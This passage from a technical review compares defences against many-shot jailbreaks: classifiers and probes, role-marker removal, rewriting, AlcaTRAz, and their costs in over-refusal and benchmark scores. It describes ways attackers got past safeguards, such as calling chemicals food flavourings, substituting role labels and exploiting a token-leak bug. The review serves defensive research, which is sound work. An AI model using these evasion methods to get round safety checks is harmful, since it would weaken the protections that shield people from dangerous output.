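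Many-shot prompts were probably in these tests, but the main results don't include a separate rate for them. Sharma and colleagues took some of the automated attacks from the many-shot paper, and they say the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. The outside testers' attempts included few-shot attacks, and no successful attack used many-shot jailbreaking. This is encouraging, since an output classifier doesn't need to read the long prompt.

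Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past a classifier that reads only the answer, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. They replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones.

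In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.

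| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in substantial detail. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and two in the exchange classifier, so the difference between the two systems' rates could easily be chance. The saving in compute is not in doubt, and the refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic.

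The main text of Cunningham and colleagues' paper doesn't mention many-shot prompts. In the tests that compared probes with other classifiers, they cut every conversation to at most 20,000 tokens, enough for about 75 demonstrations of typical length. The classifiers also cover only mass-casualty weapons, so a many-shot prompt that asks for help with fraud or for abusive messages is outside their scope, even if it would be easy to recognise.

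### Why most flags are false alarms

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. As an invented illustration, suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a many-shot attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Write π for the share of prompts that are attacks, r for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is:

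πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This comes to 0.94%. If the provider refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away about 105 ordinary prompts for each attack it stopped.

Suppose a second check reads only the flagged prompts. It catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary prompts. The table shows the results of both stages for a million prompts.

| Stage | Attacks | Ordinary prompts | Share that are attacks |
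|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The second check can use far more compute per prompt because it handles only about 1% of traffic, but the system now misses 14 or 15 attacks instead of 5.

The result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the same features misled both checks, so that the second wrongly flagged 20% of the ordinary prompts it received, about 2,000 false flags would remain and attacks would make up only 4% of all flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which favours pairing different kinds of detector. In their final system, less than 1% of the traffic that reached the second stage ended in a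 refusal.

Base rates also affect how to read test results. Of the conversations that Hu and colleagues' detector flagged, 95.9% were jailbreaks, but jailbreaks made up 42% of their test set. With the same error rates and one attack per 10,000 prompts, about 0.3% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

A single lightweight classifier raises so many false alarms that outright refusal is a poor response to its flags. Adding a warning is gentler, because a wrongly flagged user gets about 70 extra words in the prompt and probably still gets an answer. The same warning cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

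Rewriting the prompt is more likely to change what an honest user meant. Liu and colleagues tested one form of rewriting against prompt injection, using a detector to flag the document and a second tool to find and delete the planted passage. The attack still succeeded 13% of the time when the document was only a paper's abstract and 45% when it was the full paper. Deletion would be even harder to apply to a many-shot prompt, because removing the attacker's text would leave almost nothing.

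The provider can also route the prompt to a more careful check, as Anthropic's two-stage systems do. Human reviewers take too long to read a 56,000-token prompt while a customer waits, so they are more useful afterwards, for spotting repeat attackers and collecting new training examples.

A system that checks answers can stop one partway through, but the cutoff can fail. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

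### What developers have disclosed

Companies have published little about how they detect many-shot prompts in their products. In Anthropic's 2024 announcement, Anil and colleagues mentioned watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. This suggests some form of detection was in use, but the announcement included neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier flags content about biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the flagged content. The first classifier checks only for biology, so it would not flag harmful demonstrations on other topics.

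## Removing role markers and rewriting the prompt

A provider's software can process every prompt in the same way, without first identifying an attack. It can either remove the markers that make a fake dialogue look real or reword the text. Removing the markers changes a prompt the least and has the most direct evidence of working against many-shot attacks.

### How a chat template marks roles

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The provider's software adds a role marker to each message to show whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant or, in some models, a tool. In the Llama format, special tokens enclose the name of each role. After the user's latest message, the software adds an assistant marker and the model continues from there.

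Training gives these roles different meanings. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that training includes no system prompts telling a model to do something bad, so the model learns to treat system text as authoritative. Assistant text in training nearly always shows good behaviour, so the assistant's earlier turns are a good guide to its next one. If the assistant has answered three questions in French, the fourth answer should probably be in French too.

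*Role embeddings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that most training tasks reward a model for updating on evidence in its context, including evidence about how the assistant behaves. Many-shot attacks take advantage of this. If the attacker's text contains genuine role markers, no token shows that someone else wrote the earlier answers, so the model may continue them as it would its own.

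### Input sanitisation

Sanitisation software deletes the special tokens that mark roles from the user's text, then adds the provider's own markers. It leaves the text between the deleted markers unchanged, so the attacker's questions and answers still reach the model, but as part of one long user message. *Role embeddings* describes reserving the special tokens in this way as simple to implement but naive.

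One weakness of removing role markers is that an attacker can label the speakers in ordinary text instead. The software can't safely delete every such label because interviews, play scripts and customer-service logs use them too.

Removing role markers from the text of each message also doesn't help if the caller invented the assistant's turns. Many chat APIs let the caller submit a list of earlier messages, including some in the assistant's role, and the provider's software then puts genuine markers around them. The provider could reject turns that don't match its own record of the conversation, but this would also block the legitimate examples that some developers put there.

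For a customer who pastes fifty labelled complaints into a single message, sanitisation should change nothing, because ordinary examples rarely contain special tokens.

### The test on Llama

Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitisation on Llama-3.1-8B, assuming that the attacker replaces the missing role markers with substitutes. For each prompt, they randomly chose plausible labels for the two speakers and used them throughout. They compared these prompts with ones that contained genuine markers, representing a provider that filters nothing.

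Three of their datasets paired harmful questions with compliant answers. The fourth, built from data by Anil and colleagues, showed an assistant insulting the user. For 100 target questions per dataset, the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 0 to 48 in steps of two and measured the average NLL per token of a chosen inappropriate answer. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL.

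The table gives the slope of each line (the change in log NLL each time the number of demonstrations doubles), followed by the log NLL at the longest prompt. Defenders want a slope of zero or above and a high final value. The last two columns are for a version of the model the researchers fine-tuned against the attack.

| Dataset | Original model, substitute markers | Fine-tuned model, genuine markers | Fine-tuned model, substitute markers |
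|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022; −0.06 | −0.011; 0.03 | −0.013; 0.03 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003; 0.16 | +0.010; 0.21 | +0.003; 0.22 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007; 0.15 | +0.002; 0.16 | +0.001; 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013; 0.29 | +0.001; 0.36 | +0.005; 0.39 |

Sanitisation significantly flattened the original model's slope on the three sets of harmful questions but not on the insults, where the slope was −0.013 with both genuine and substitute markers. On the first set of harmful questions, the final log NLL rose from −0.11 with genuine markers to −0.06 with substitutes.

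This seemingly small change had a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers generated a response to each target question at the longest prompt length and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge whether it was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge found inappropriate, with Claude's figure first.

| Dataset | Original, genuine | Original, substitute | Fine-tuned, genuine | Fine-tuned, substitute |
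|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 44 / 46 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Harmful questions 2 | 29 / 29 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Harmful questions 3 | 21 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Insults | 96 / 97 | 73 / 54 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 2 |

Sanitisation alone practically ended the jailbreaks on three of the four datasets. Such a small change in NLL could matter so much partly because NLL is averaged over every token of a long answer, while refusal seems to depend on the first few. Substitute markers might make a compliant opening much less likely while barely changing the likelihood of the rest.

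Sanitisation was much less effective against insults. The model still insulted the user in more than half of its responses to the longest prompts. With four demonstrations, sanitisation made no clear difference. Both judges found 42% of responses inappropriate with genuine role markers. With substitutes, Claude found 51% inappropriate and GPT-4 found 40%. The target questions in this dataset are harmless and only the style of the answer can be inappropriate, so the model has less reason to refuse.

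The result on the first set of harmful questions may also not hold for longer prompts. If the sanitised slope of −0.022 continued, the log NLL would fall to −0.11 at roughly 150 to 230 demonstrations. The attack with genuine markers succeeded almost half the time at that value. The prompt would need about 19,000 to 29,000 tokens, more than the 8,192 the researchers allowed but well within many current context windows. This is only a rough warning, because the same NLL may not produce the same success rate with different markers.

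### What fine-tuning and steering added

Fine-tuning largely solved the problem with insults. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on about 4,000 examples that mixed many-shot attacks with ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks. Each attack ended with an appropriate reply, and half of the attacks used genuine role markers while the other half used substitutes. After training, the judges rated at most 4% of responses to the longest prompts as inappropriate, and at most 8% with four demonstrations. Most slopes were flat or slightly positive, where a positive slope means that extra demonstrations made the inappropriate answer less likely.

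Combining fine-tuning with sanitisation gave the highest final NLL on three datasets and tied with fine-tuning alone on the other. The judged responses differ little between the two, because fine-tuning alone had already nearly eliminated the jailbreaks. Only the first set of harmful questions kept a clearly negative slope after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to work on that set at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They base this on jailbreaks starting at an NLL of about 1.0 (a log of zero). That threshold is approximate, since the original model with substitute markers was already slightly below it but gave an inappropriate response only 1% of the time.

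They also tried to correct the confusion about authorship directly through activation steering, adding vectors to the model's activations to make text from the user seem like the user's and not the model's own. One vector came from earlier work on how the model recognises its own writing, and the others from contrasts between user and assistant markers or the text inside them. None of these vectors gave a usable defence, and training the model with them applied did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

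### Why changes of format sometimes help the attacker

Anil and colleagues' 2024 findings on formatting were less encouraging. They reasoned that a provider could look for repeated dialogue turns, so they tested three ways to disguise them on Claude 2.0: swapping the user and assistant tags, translating the dialogue into another language, and replacing the tags with "Question" and "Answer". All three shifted the intercept of the power law substantially but left the slope much the same. The changes also seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because the new formats were unlike anything in the model's safety training.

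Ackerman and Panickssery present their results as contradicting this, but most of the difference has plausible explanations. They suspect that Llama-3.1-8B resisted the sanitised attacks partly because it was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. A more capable model would probably work out from the text which speaker was the assistant, so sanitisation would protect it less.

The choice of dataset also matters, because Anil and colleagues tested the format changes only on insults, the one dataset where Ackerman and Panickssery also found no change in the slope. The two groups therefore agree about the slope on insults. They disagree about the intercept, because substitute markers made insults less likely on Llama, whereas the new formats seemed to make them more likely on Claude.

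The choice of labels may explain some of this. Pretraining text contains many lists labelled "Question" and "Answer". Ackerman and Panickssery's random tags are much less familiar, so the attacks in their test may be easier to defend against than an attack with well-chosen labels.

Sanitisation is still worth doing because it takes almost no compute and rarely affects legitimate text. But a provider with a large model and a long context window should expect it to shift the intercept at best, not change the exponent.

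### Paraphrase, summary and removal

The provider can also use a second model to rewrite the user's text before the main model receives it. How well this works depends on what the rewriting removes from prompts such as the customer's fifty labelled complaints or an attacker's fifty harmful demonstrations.

Paraphrasing can break an optimised suffix, but a faithful paraphrase of a many-shot prompt would still show an assistant complying fifty times. The translation test by Anil and colleagues supports this, since the attack still worked after translation changed nearly every word. A paraphrasing model might refuse to reproduce harmful answers, but then the refusal would stop the attack, rather than the paraphrasing. The customer would probably still get usable labels from paraphrased complaints, although paraphrasing could blur distinctions that depend on wording, such as "late" versus "lost".

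A summary removes more, and might reduce the attacker's prompt to a sentence saying that the user supplied some questions and answers and now wants an answer to the last one. The main model would then receive few or no demonstrations, and the power law suggests that the attack would lose most of its strength. Summarising would also remove a lot of useful detail from a customer's legitimate prompt. "The user wants complaints sorted into billing, delivery and faults" conveys the task, but not how the customer sorted the borderline cases, which may be why they included fifty examples. The summarising model also has to read the whole attack and could itself be vulnerable to it.

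A stronger version removes every example and keeps only the final question. This could work very well against an attacker if the software can find examples that use unfamiliar labels or another language. But it would also reduce the customer's prompt to a single complaint, perhaps with no instruction, and the model might reply with an apology instead of a label.

Removing only the harmful examples would be fairer to the customer, whose ordinary examples would stay in the prompt. Dai and Patel's results suggest that ordinary examples do not usually help the attacker. However, the provider would need a classifier to check each pair separately, and any harmful pairs it missed would remain as demonstrations.

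### AlcaTRAz and rule-based changes

A defence can rewrite a prompt using rules instead of a second model. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026) describes several defences that alter the surface of the text. One splits words into unusual tokens. Another, SmoothLLM, makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and combines the results. The paper's own method changes each prompt once, using a fixed rule.

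The rule inserts punctuation at chosen positions, each a fraction of the prompt's length, such as a third of the way through. It puts characters before a word, after it or on both sides, without changing the words. A question about train times might become "!!! When does [the" train leave/;~?"

Reš and colleagues found the rule by genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. They started with 50 random rules, tested each one, combined and mutated the best, and repeated the process for 105 generations. They tested each rule on 230 training prompts, made from ten harmful requests, each in its plain form and under 22 jailbreaks. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (no answer) to 10 (full compliance), and the search favoured rules that produced low scores and added little text. The search did not reward good answers to harmless questions.

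They then tested the best rule on 33 open-weight models, with 1,120 other harmful requests, the same 22 jailbreaks, and 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. They compared it with Llama Guard, goal prioritisation, and RA-LLM, which randomly drops tokens from the prompt. On the Quora questions, a score of 10 means a full answer.

| Defence | Mean score, harmful prompts | Harmful prompts scoring 8–10 | Mean score, Quora questions |
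|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal prioritisation | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

AlcaTRAz almost halved the share of severe responses and barely affected the answers to short ordinary questions. This is a better balance than the other three defences achieved, but more than a quarter of harmful prompts still scored 8 or higher. Llama Guard's score of 1.10 on Quora questions means it blocked nearly everything. This looks more like a problem with its settings than a fair measure of the classifier, and Reš and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on their implementation.

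The judge gives a score of zero to any response that doesn't answer the request, so a confused response counts as safe. The judge also guided the search, which could have favoured a rule that exploits the judge's quirks. Reš and colleagues did not compare their rule with random punctuation, so it is unclear whether the search was necessary.

There is little reason to expect AlcaTRAz to stop a many-shot attack. It relies on small disruptions breaking a jailbreak's structure while leaving a normal question readable, but many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0 survived much bigger changes. A small rule also has only a few insertion points, however long the prompt is. With ten, it could alter at most ten of 205 demonstrations, and even those would keep their original words. One of the 22 jailbreaks is labelled "ica", the usual abbreviation for the In-Context Attack, but the overall results mostly reflect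 other kinds of attack.

For the customer with fifty complaints, a few stray characters would probably do little harm unless they landed in a label and the model copied them into its answer. They could do more damage in a prompt containing code or a data table, where punctuation has a fixed meaning. Reš and colleagues tested only short, single questions.

### Capping the length of the context

Capping the number of tokens in a prompt also limits the number of demonstrations. A cap of 4,000 tokens, about the size of a context window at the start of 2023, would fit about 15 demonstrations of the length that Anil and colleagues used. Some attacks would still work, since four demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B insult the user 42% of the time.

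## What the defences cost ordinary users

Defences that add refusals or a warning leave the user's words intact, but the added text can still affect the answer. The model may refuse a harmless request, answer it less well, or learn less from the examples the user supplied. Researchers have measured the first two effects for some defences, but there is almost no evidence about the third, which matters most to people who rely on in-context learning.

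### Legitimate prompts that resemble an attack

Content moderators probably have the most to lose from these defences. A forum's staff might paste in 60 comments, each labelled "allowed", "harassment" or "threat", and ask the model to label the next one. This prompt resembles a many-shot attack because it is a long run of toxic text in labelled pairs, with one unlabelled item at the end. If the provider has added a warning that the user may be trying to trick the model, the toxic comments make the warning look justified. The moderators need only a one-word label, so a refusal is useless to them.

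Researchers who build safety datasets have an even harder problem. Training a classifier to detect harmful answers requires examples of them, so a researcher may give a model 30 harmful question-and-answer pairs and request more. This prompt could be identical to an attacker's. No defence that only processes text can distinguish the two, so the provider would have to rely on what it knows about the customer.

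Even harmless long chat logs are risky because of their format. Suppose a support manager writes "Summarise this conversation" and pastes a long transcript underneath. SafeEnd would add its refusal example, which is also a question and a reply, straight after the transcript. The model might mistake it for the last exchange and report that the customer tried to get around a security check. Nobody seems to have tested this.

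The defences are unlikely to make a model refuse a prompt with many harmless examples, such as the customer's fifty labelled complaints, but they may make the examples less useful. If a warning works by making the model discount demonstrations, the model may discount honest ones too. With SafeEnd, the last thing the model reads would be a refusal instead of the complaint that needs a label. The In-Context Defense should interfere less because its refusals are far from the question.

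### Benchmark scores with refusals added

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* reports GLUE and MT-Bench results for the In-Context Defense. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers a judge model scores out of 10.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
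| GLUE, Vicuna | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| GLUE, GPT-4 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.68 | 6.78 | 6.59 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 | 8.89 | 9.17 | 9.24 |

The changes are small and inconsistent in direction. One refusal lowered Vicuna's GLUE score by 1.9 points and the second restored 1.4, which looks more like noise than a loss that grows with each refusal. GPT-4 improved on both benchmarks, which Wei and colleagues call intriguing but don't explain.

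They also say that their method, unlike filters and detectors, doesn't tend to reject harmless prompts. These benchmarks can't show that, because few of the questions resemble harmful requests. A model that had become much more likely to refuse borderline questions could get the same scores.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SafeEnd, used seven benchmarks covering school maths, science, general conversation and questions about long documents. The table shows the average loss in points on the six benchmarks scored out of 100, calculated from the paper's results. SafeEnd lowered the score on the seventh, MT-Bench, by 0.1 on every model.

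| Model | In-Context Defense (ten refusals) | Goal prioritisation | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

All these losses are small compared with SafeEnd's reported effect on attacks. They are probably real, because SafeEnd lowered the score in all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas by chance about half the scores would have risen. But the results are suspiciously regular. In all 28, SafeEnd lowered the score the least, the ten refusals lowered it more and goal prioritisation lowered it the most. Benchmark scores usually vary enough between runs to change that order in at least one combination, particularly when the gaps are a few tenths of a point. The paper gives no margins of error, so the exact figures need an independent check.

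The goal prioritisation column may describe a different method from the one other papers call by that name. SafeEnd's developers say their version generates five candidate responses and ranks them, whereas the original method adds an instruction to put safety first. In the AlcaTRAz tests, goal prioritisation lowered scores on ordinary questions by nearly three points out of 10, a much larger loss than any in the table. How much an added instruction reduces the quality of ordinary answers therefore seems to depend heavily on its wording or implementation, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about another.

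### Over-refusal

SafeEnd's developers also ran two tests for over-refusal. XSTest contains safe questions that look harmful, and OKTest contains everyday questions that a model should answer. The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that received a refusal or an unhelpful answer. MUSE is one of the two retraining methods in the SafeEnd comparison.

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
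|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd made little difference in three of the four rows. Qwen's refusal rate on OKTest doubled, but from a very low starting point. If the test had 250 questions (an assumed number), refusals would have risen from four to eight, which could easily be chance.

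In the comparison, SafeEnd causes fewer needless refusals than one retraining method, but the In-Context Defense, goal prioritisation and both closed models are not included. There is no equivalent figure for the Cautionary Warning Defense. Both tests also use separate questions, and a borderline question on its own is a much easier case than the moderators' prompt, in which 60 toxic comments come before the request and a refusal comes after it.

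### Time and tokens

Adding text to the prompt slows responses very little. Wei and colleagues found that adding two refusals made Vicuna about 2% slower and GPT-4 less than 1% slower. On a prompt with 64 demonstrations, SafeEnd's developers measured an extra 0.05 seconds for their single example on Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.3 seconds for ten refusals. The perplexity filter added about 0.9 seconds because it needs another pass through the prompt, and generating and ranking five answers added about 7.5 seconds.

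The shortest defences also add few tokens. SafeEnd's example has 16 words, or roughly 20 tokens, and the two texts of the Cautionary Warning Defense total about 90 tokens. Adding 90 tokens nearly triples the input for a 50-token question but lengthens a 5,000-token document by less than 2%. In most chat products, generating the answer takes more compute than processing a short prompt.

Long sets of refusals can take space from the user's own examples. At 50 tokens each, twenty refusal pairs fill about a quarter of Vicuna's 4,096-token context window, though this hardly matters with a window of a million tokens. If the defence text comes at the start of every prompt, the provider can process it once and reuse the result for all users, but text that comes after the user's question has to go through the model each time.

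### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these measurements come from prompts in which the user supplies no examples. The SafeEnd paper runs GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without examples, and XSTest and OKTest have none either. Of the two long-document benchmarks, Loong tests whether a model can find and combine facts across several texts, which is useful evidence for someone who pastes in a report. LongBench v2 includes some tasks about learning from long inputs and some about dialogue histories, but the SafeEnd paper gives only the overall score, which fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and doesn't vary the number of examples.

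A defence could do well on all of these and still damage few-shot use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer's labelled examples follow the power law with K = 0 and C = 2, and that the defence lowers the exponent α from 0.5 to 0.4. The table shows the probability that the model gives the correct one-word label.

| Examples in the prompt | No defence (α = 0.5) | With defence (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
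| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 37% | 32% |
| 16 | 61% | 52% |
| 64 | 78% | 68% |
| 256 | 88% | 80% |

If a defence lowered the exponent for harmless examples along with harmful ones, the model would make about 20 mistakes in 100 instead of 12 for a customer who uses 256 examples per prompt. A benchmark with one example per prompt would not detect this difference.

A brief search found no study that tests defences that add text to the prompt on harmless few-shot or many-shot tasks, but the search was too limited to show that none exists.

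### How one team tested a fine-tuned model

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether harmless examples still worked by comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning against many-shot attacks. They didn't test this for defences that add text to the prompt, and their results don't show how much input sanitisation alone harms ordinary use. Their methods would work just as well for testing a warning or a refusal example.

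The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original on a number puzzle whose rule had to be worked out from examples. The prompt contained between 1 and 64 examples and no instructions. Each example paired a sequence of 16 ones and zeros with a sequence of 16 "evens" and "odds", presumably showing whether the count of ones so far was even or odd. In earlier trials, more examples had improved performance up to a point.

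This is good evidence that the training left at least one kind of in-context learning intact. However, the training data included number-sequence tasks intended to preserve this ability, so a number puzzle may have been an easy test. A task with labelled insults or threats would have been harder, because the training had taught the model to resist such examples.

The over-refusal test used 200 toxic requests and 200 harmless but suspicious-looking ones, sampled from the public benchmark OR-Bench. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the toxic ones. Using both sets is sensible because a model that answered everything would have no over-refusals.

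On MT-Bench, their original model scored 7.85 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.33 to 0.57. An interval that wide can't distinguish a harmless defence from one that lowers the score by half a point. The In-Context Defense and SafeEnd changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.35, so in a comparison of similar precision, most or all of those changes would be indistinguishable from no change.

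Paired comparisons were more sensitive. Ackerman and Panickssery gave two judge models long harmless conversations and asked which model's reply was more appropriate, showing each pair twice with the order reversed. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with different models, the judges preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 18% to 22% of the time. When they rated replies one at a time, they found no difference. The fine-tuned model explained itself less and used fewer lists, which some users might like. If a warning changed a model's ordinary style in the same way, MT-Bench and yes-or-no ratings would probably not reveal it.

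### When harmless examples stopped helping

Anil and colleagues found a more worrying side effect in 2024, also from training. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies both to many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations and to harmless demonstrations, then gave it up to 30 examples. After enough training, the slope of the learning curve for harmless examples approached zero, and adding them no longer raised the likelihood of a harmless answer.

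Since the exponent for harmful examples hadn't fallen, this looks like the worst combination, with the model still learning from the attacker's examples but not from anyone else's. If the training had damaged harmless in-context learning in general, the customer's fifty complaints would have become nearly useless.

A milder interpretation is that training had already taught the model to give harmless answers, so examples of harmless answers may have added nothing new. Anil and colleagues lean this way when they describe the network as having learned the distribution of benign answers. If so, the customer's examples would still help, since fine-tuning can't have taught the model how one particular company sorts its complaints. The parity result on Llama gives some support to this interpretation, although it comes from a different model and different training data.

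After reinforcement learning against many-shot prompts, a smaller version of Claude 2.0 also gained no benefit from harmless examples, and it became less likely to give the harmless answers in the test. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had moved away from those answers. If so, the likelihood of a fixed answer is a poor measure of how much users lose when many answers would be equally good. Tasks with a single correct answer, such as a label, avoid this problem.

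### The missing test

The missing experiment is a straightforward comparison of how well a model learns harmless tasks with and without each defence, given 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 examples.

The test tasks should depend on the examples. A model can already tell an angry comment from a polite one, so a defence might stop it learning from examples without lowering its score on that task. One solution is to label the comments with arbitrary codes, such as K, M and R, so that the model has to work out from the examples what each code means.

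Half of the tasks should have neutral subject matter, such as sorting complaints, and half sensitive subject matter, such as sorting threats from insults. Both halves should use the same format and number of categories. If a defence harms performance only on the sensitive tasks, the subject matter is the likely cause. If it harms performance on both, the added text is probably interfering with in-context learning itself.

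The defences to compare are the In-Context Defense with 2 and 20 refusals, SafeEnd, and the Cautionary Warning Defense. Each needs a control with neutral text of the same length in the same position. SafeEnd's developers acknowledge that their example may interact with an application's own formatting, and the control would show whether a neutral exchange at the end of the prompt causes the same problem.

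Ackerman and Panickssery built each longer prompt by adding examples to the shorter one, which is worth copying because it stops the choice of examples from distorting the curve. The researchers should record accuracy, refusals and the negative log-likelihood of the correct label at each length. They could then fit the power law and see which of its parameters the defence had changed:

| Change with the defence | Effect on the user |
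|---|---|
| C rises, α stays the same | The user needs more examples to get the same result |
| α falls | Every added example helps less, and the gap widens |
| K rises | Accuracy has a limit that no number of examples can overcome |
| Refusals increase with the number of examples, on sensitive tasks only | The model is mistaking honest examples for an attack |

A higher C is the least serious change. With α at 0.5, a user needs 21% more examples to offset a 10% increase in C, which is a minor nuisance for someone who has plenty. A lower α is much worse for users with large sets of examples, who may never find out why the model performs badly.

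Detecting a small effect takes many questions. A study with separate questions for each condition would need nearly 4,000 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. Asking the same questions with and without the defence would reduce that number. At 256 examples, the effect may be large enough to detect with a few hundred questions.

Labelling tasks don't cover the support manager's transcript, so the experiment also needs long chat logs to summarise, with the instruction before the log in half the prompts and after it in the rest. The researchers could then count the summaries that mention the refusal or warning the defence added.

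## How the defences hold up when attackers know about them

In most of the tests described so far, researchers compared an existing attack's success rate with and without a defence. A real attacker can change a refused prompt and try again, and may have read the paper that introduced the defence. Success rates for fixed attacks are weak evidence of how well a defence would work against such an attacker.

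### Three levels of knowledge

Reš and colleagues, who developed AlcaTRAz, distinguish attackers by what they know:

- An unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model and doesn't know that a defence is running.
- A defence-aware attacker knows that some defence acts on the prompt, but not its exact rule.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can adjust the prompt against the whole defended system. Researchers usually call this attacker adaptive.

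Reš and colleagues tested only attackers who don't know about the defence. They say this gap is common in research on prompt-level defences, and they claim no robustness against a rule-aware attacker. One of their 22 jailbreaks uses an automated search, and its median score was still 8 out of 10 with AlcaTRAz in place. An attacker could run the same kind of search against the defended system.

The table sorts the main defences by the most informed attacker each was tested against. For older methods such as goal prioritisation and Llama Guard, it covers only the comparisons in the papers that introduced SafeEnd and AlcaTRAz.

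| Defence | Most informed attacker | Attack in that test |
|---|---|---|
| In-Context Defense, self-reminders | Rule-aware | Text optimised with the defence in place |
| MINE filter (prompt injection) | Rule-aware | Injection designed to pass the filter |
| SmoothLLM | Rule-aware | Adaptive attacks by other researchers |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Defence-aware | People making repeated attempts |
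| Input sanitisation | Defence-aware | Substitute labels in place of role markers |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | Unaware | Plain many-shot prompts |
| SafeEnd | Unaware | Existing many-shot and multi-turn attacks |
| Safety Context Retrieval | Unaware | Existing jailbreaks |
| Role, task and misuse instructions | Unaware | Mostly fixed jailbreak templates |
| AlcaTRAz, goal prioritisation, Llama Guard | Unaware | Existing jailbreaks |
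| Trained conversation detector, layer skipping | Unaware | Fixed test sets |
| Reminder and sandwich prompts (prompt injection) | Unaware | Injections designed without regard to these prompts |
| Paraphrase, summary, removal of examples | None | No test on many-shot prompts |

Ackerman and Panickssery only partly tested input sanitisation against an informed attacker. They assumed an attacker who replaces the role markers with new labels, which requires knowing that the software removes the originals. But they chose the new labels at random instead of searching for the most effective ones, and Anil and colleagues found that some changes of format helped the attacker on Claude 2.0.

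None of the rule-aware tests used harmful demonstrations. The strongest evidence about adaptive attackers therefore comes from other kinds of attack.

### Optimised attacks on the In-Context Defense

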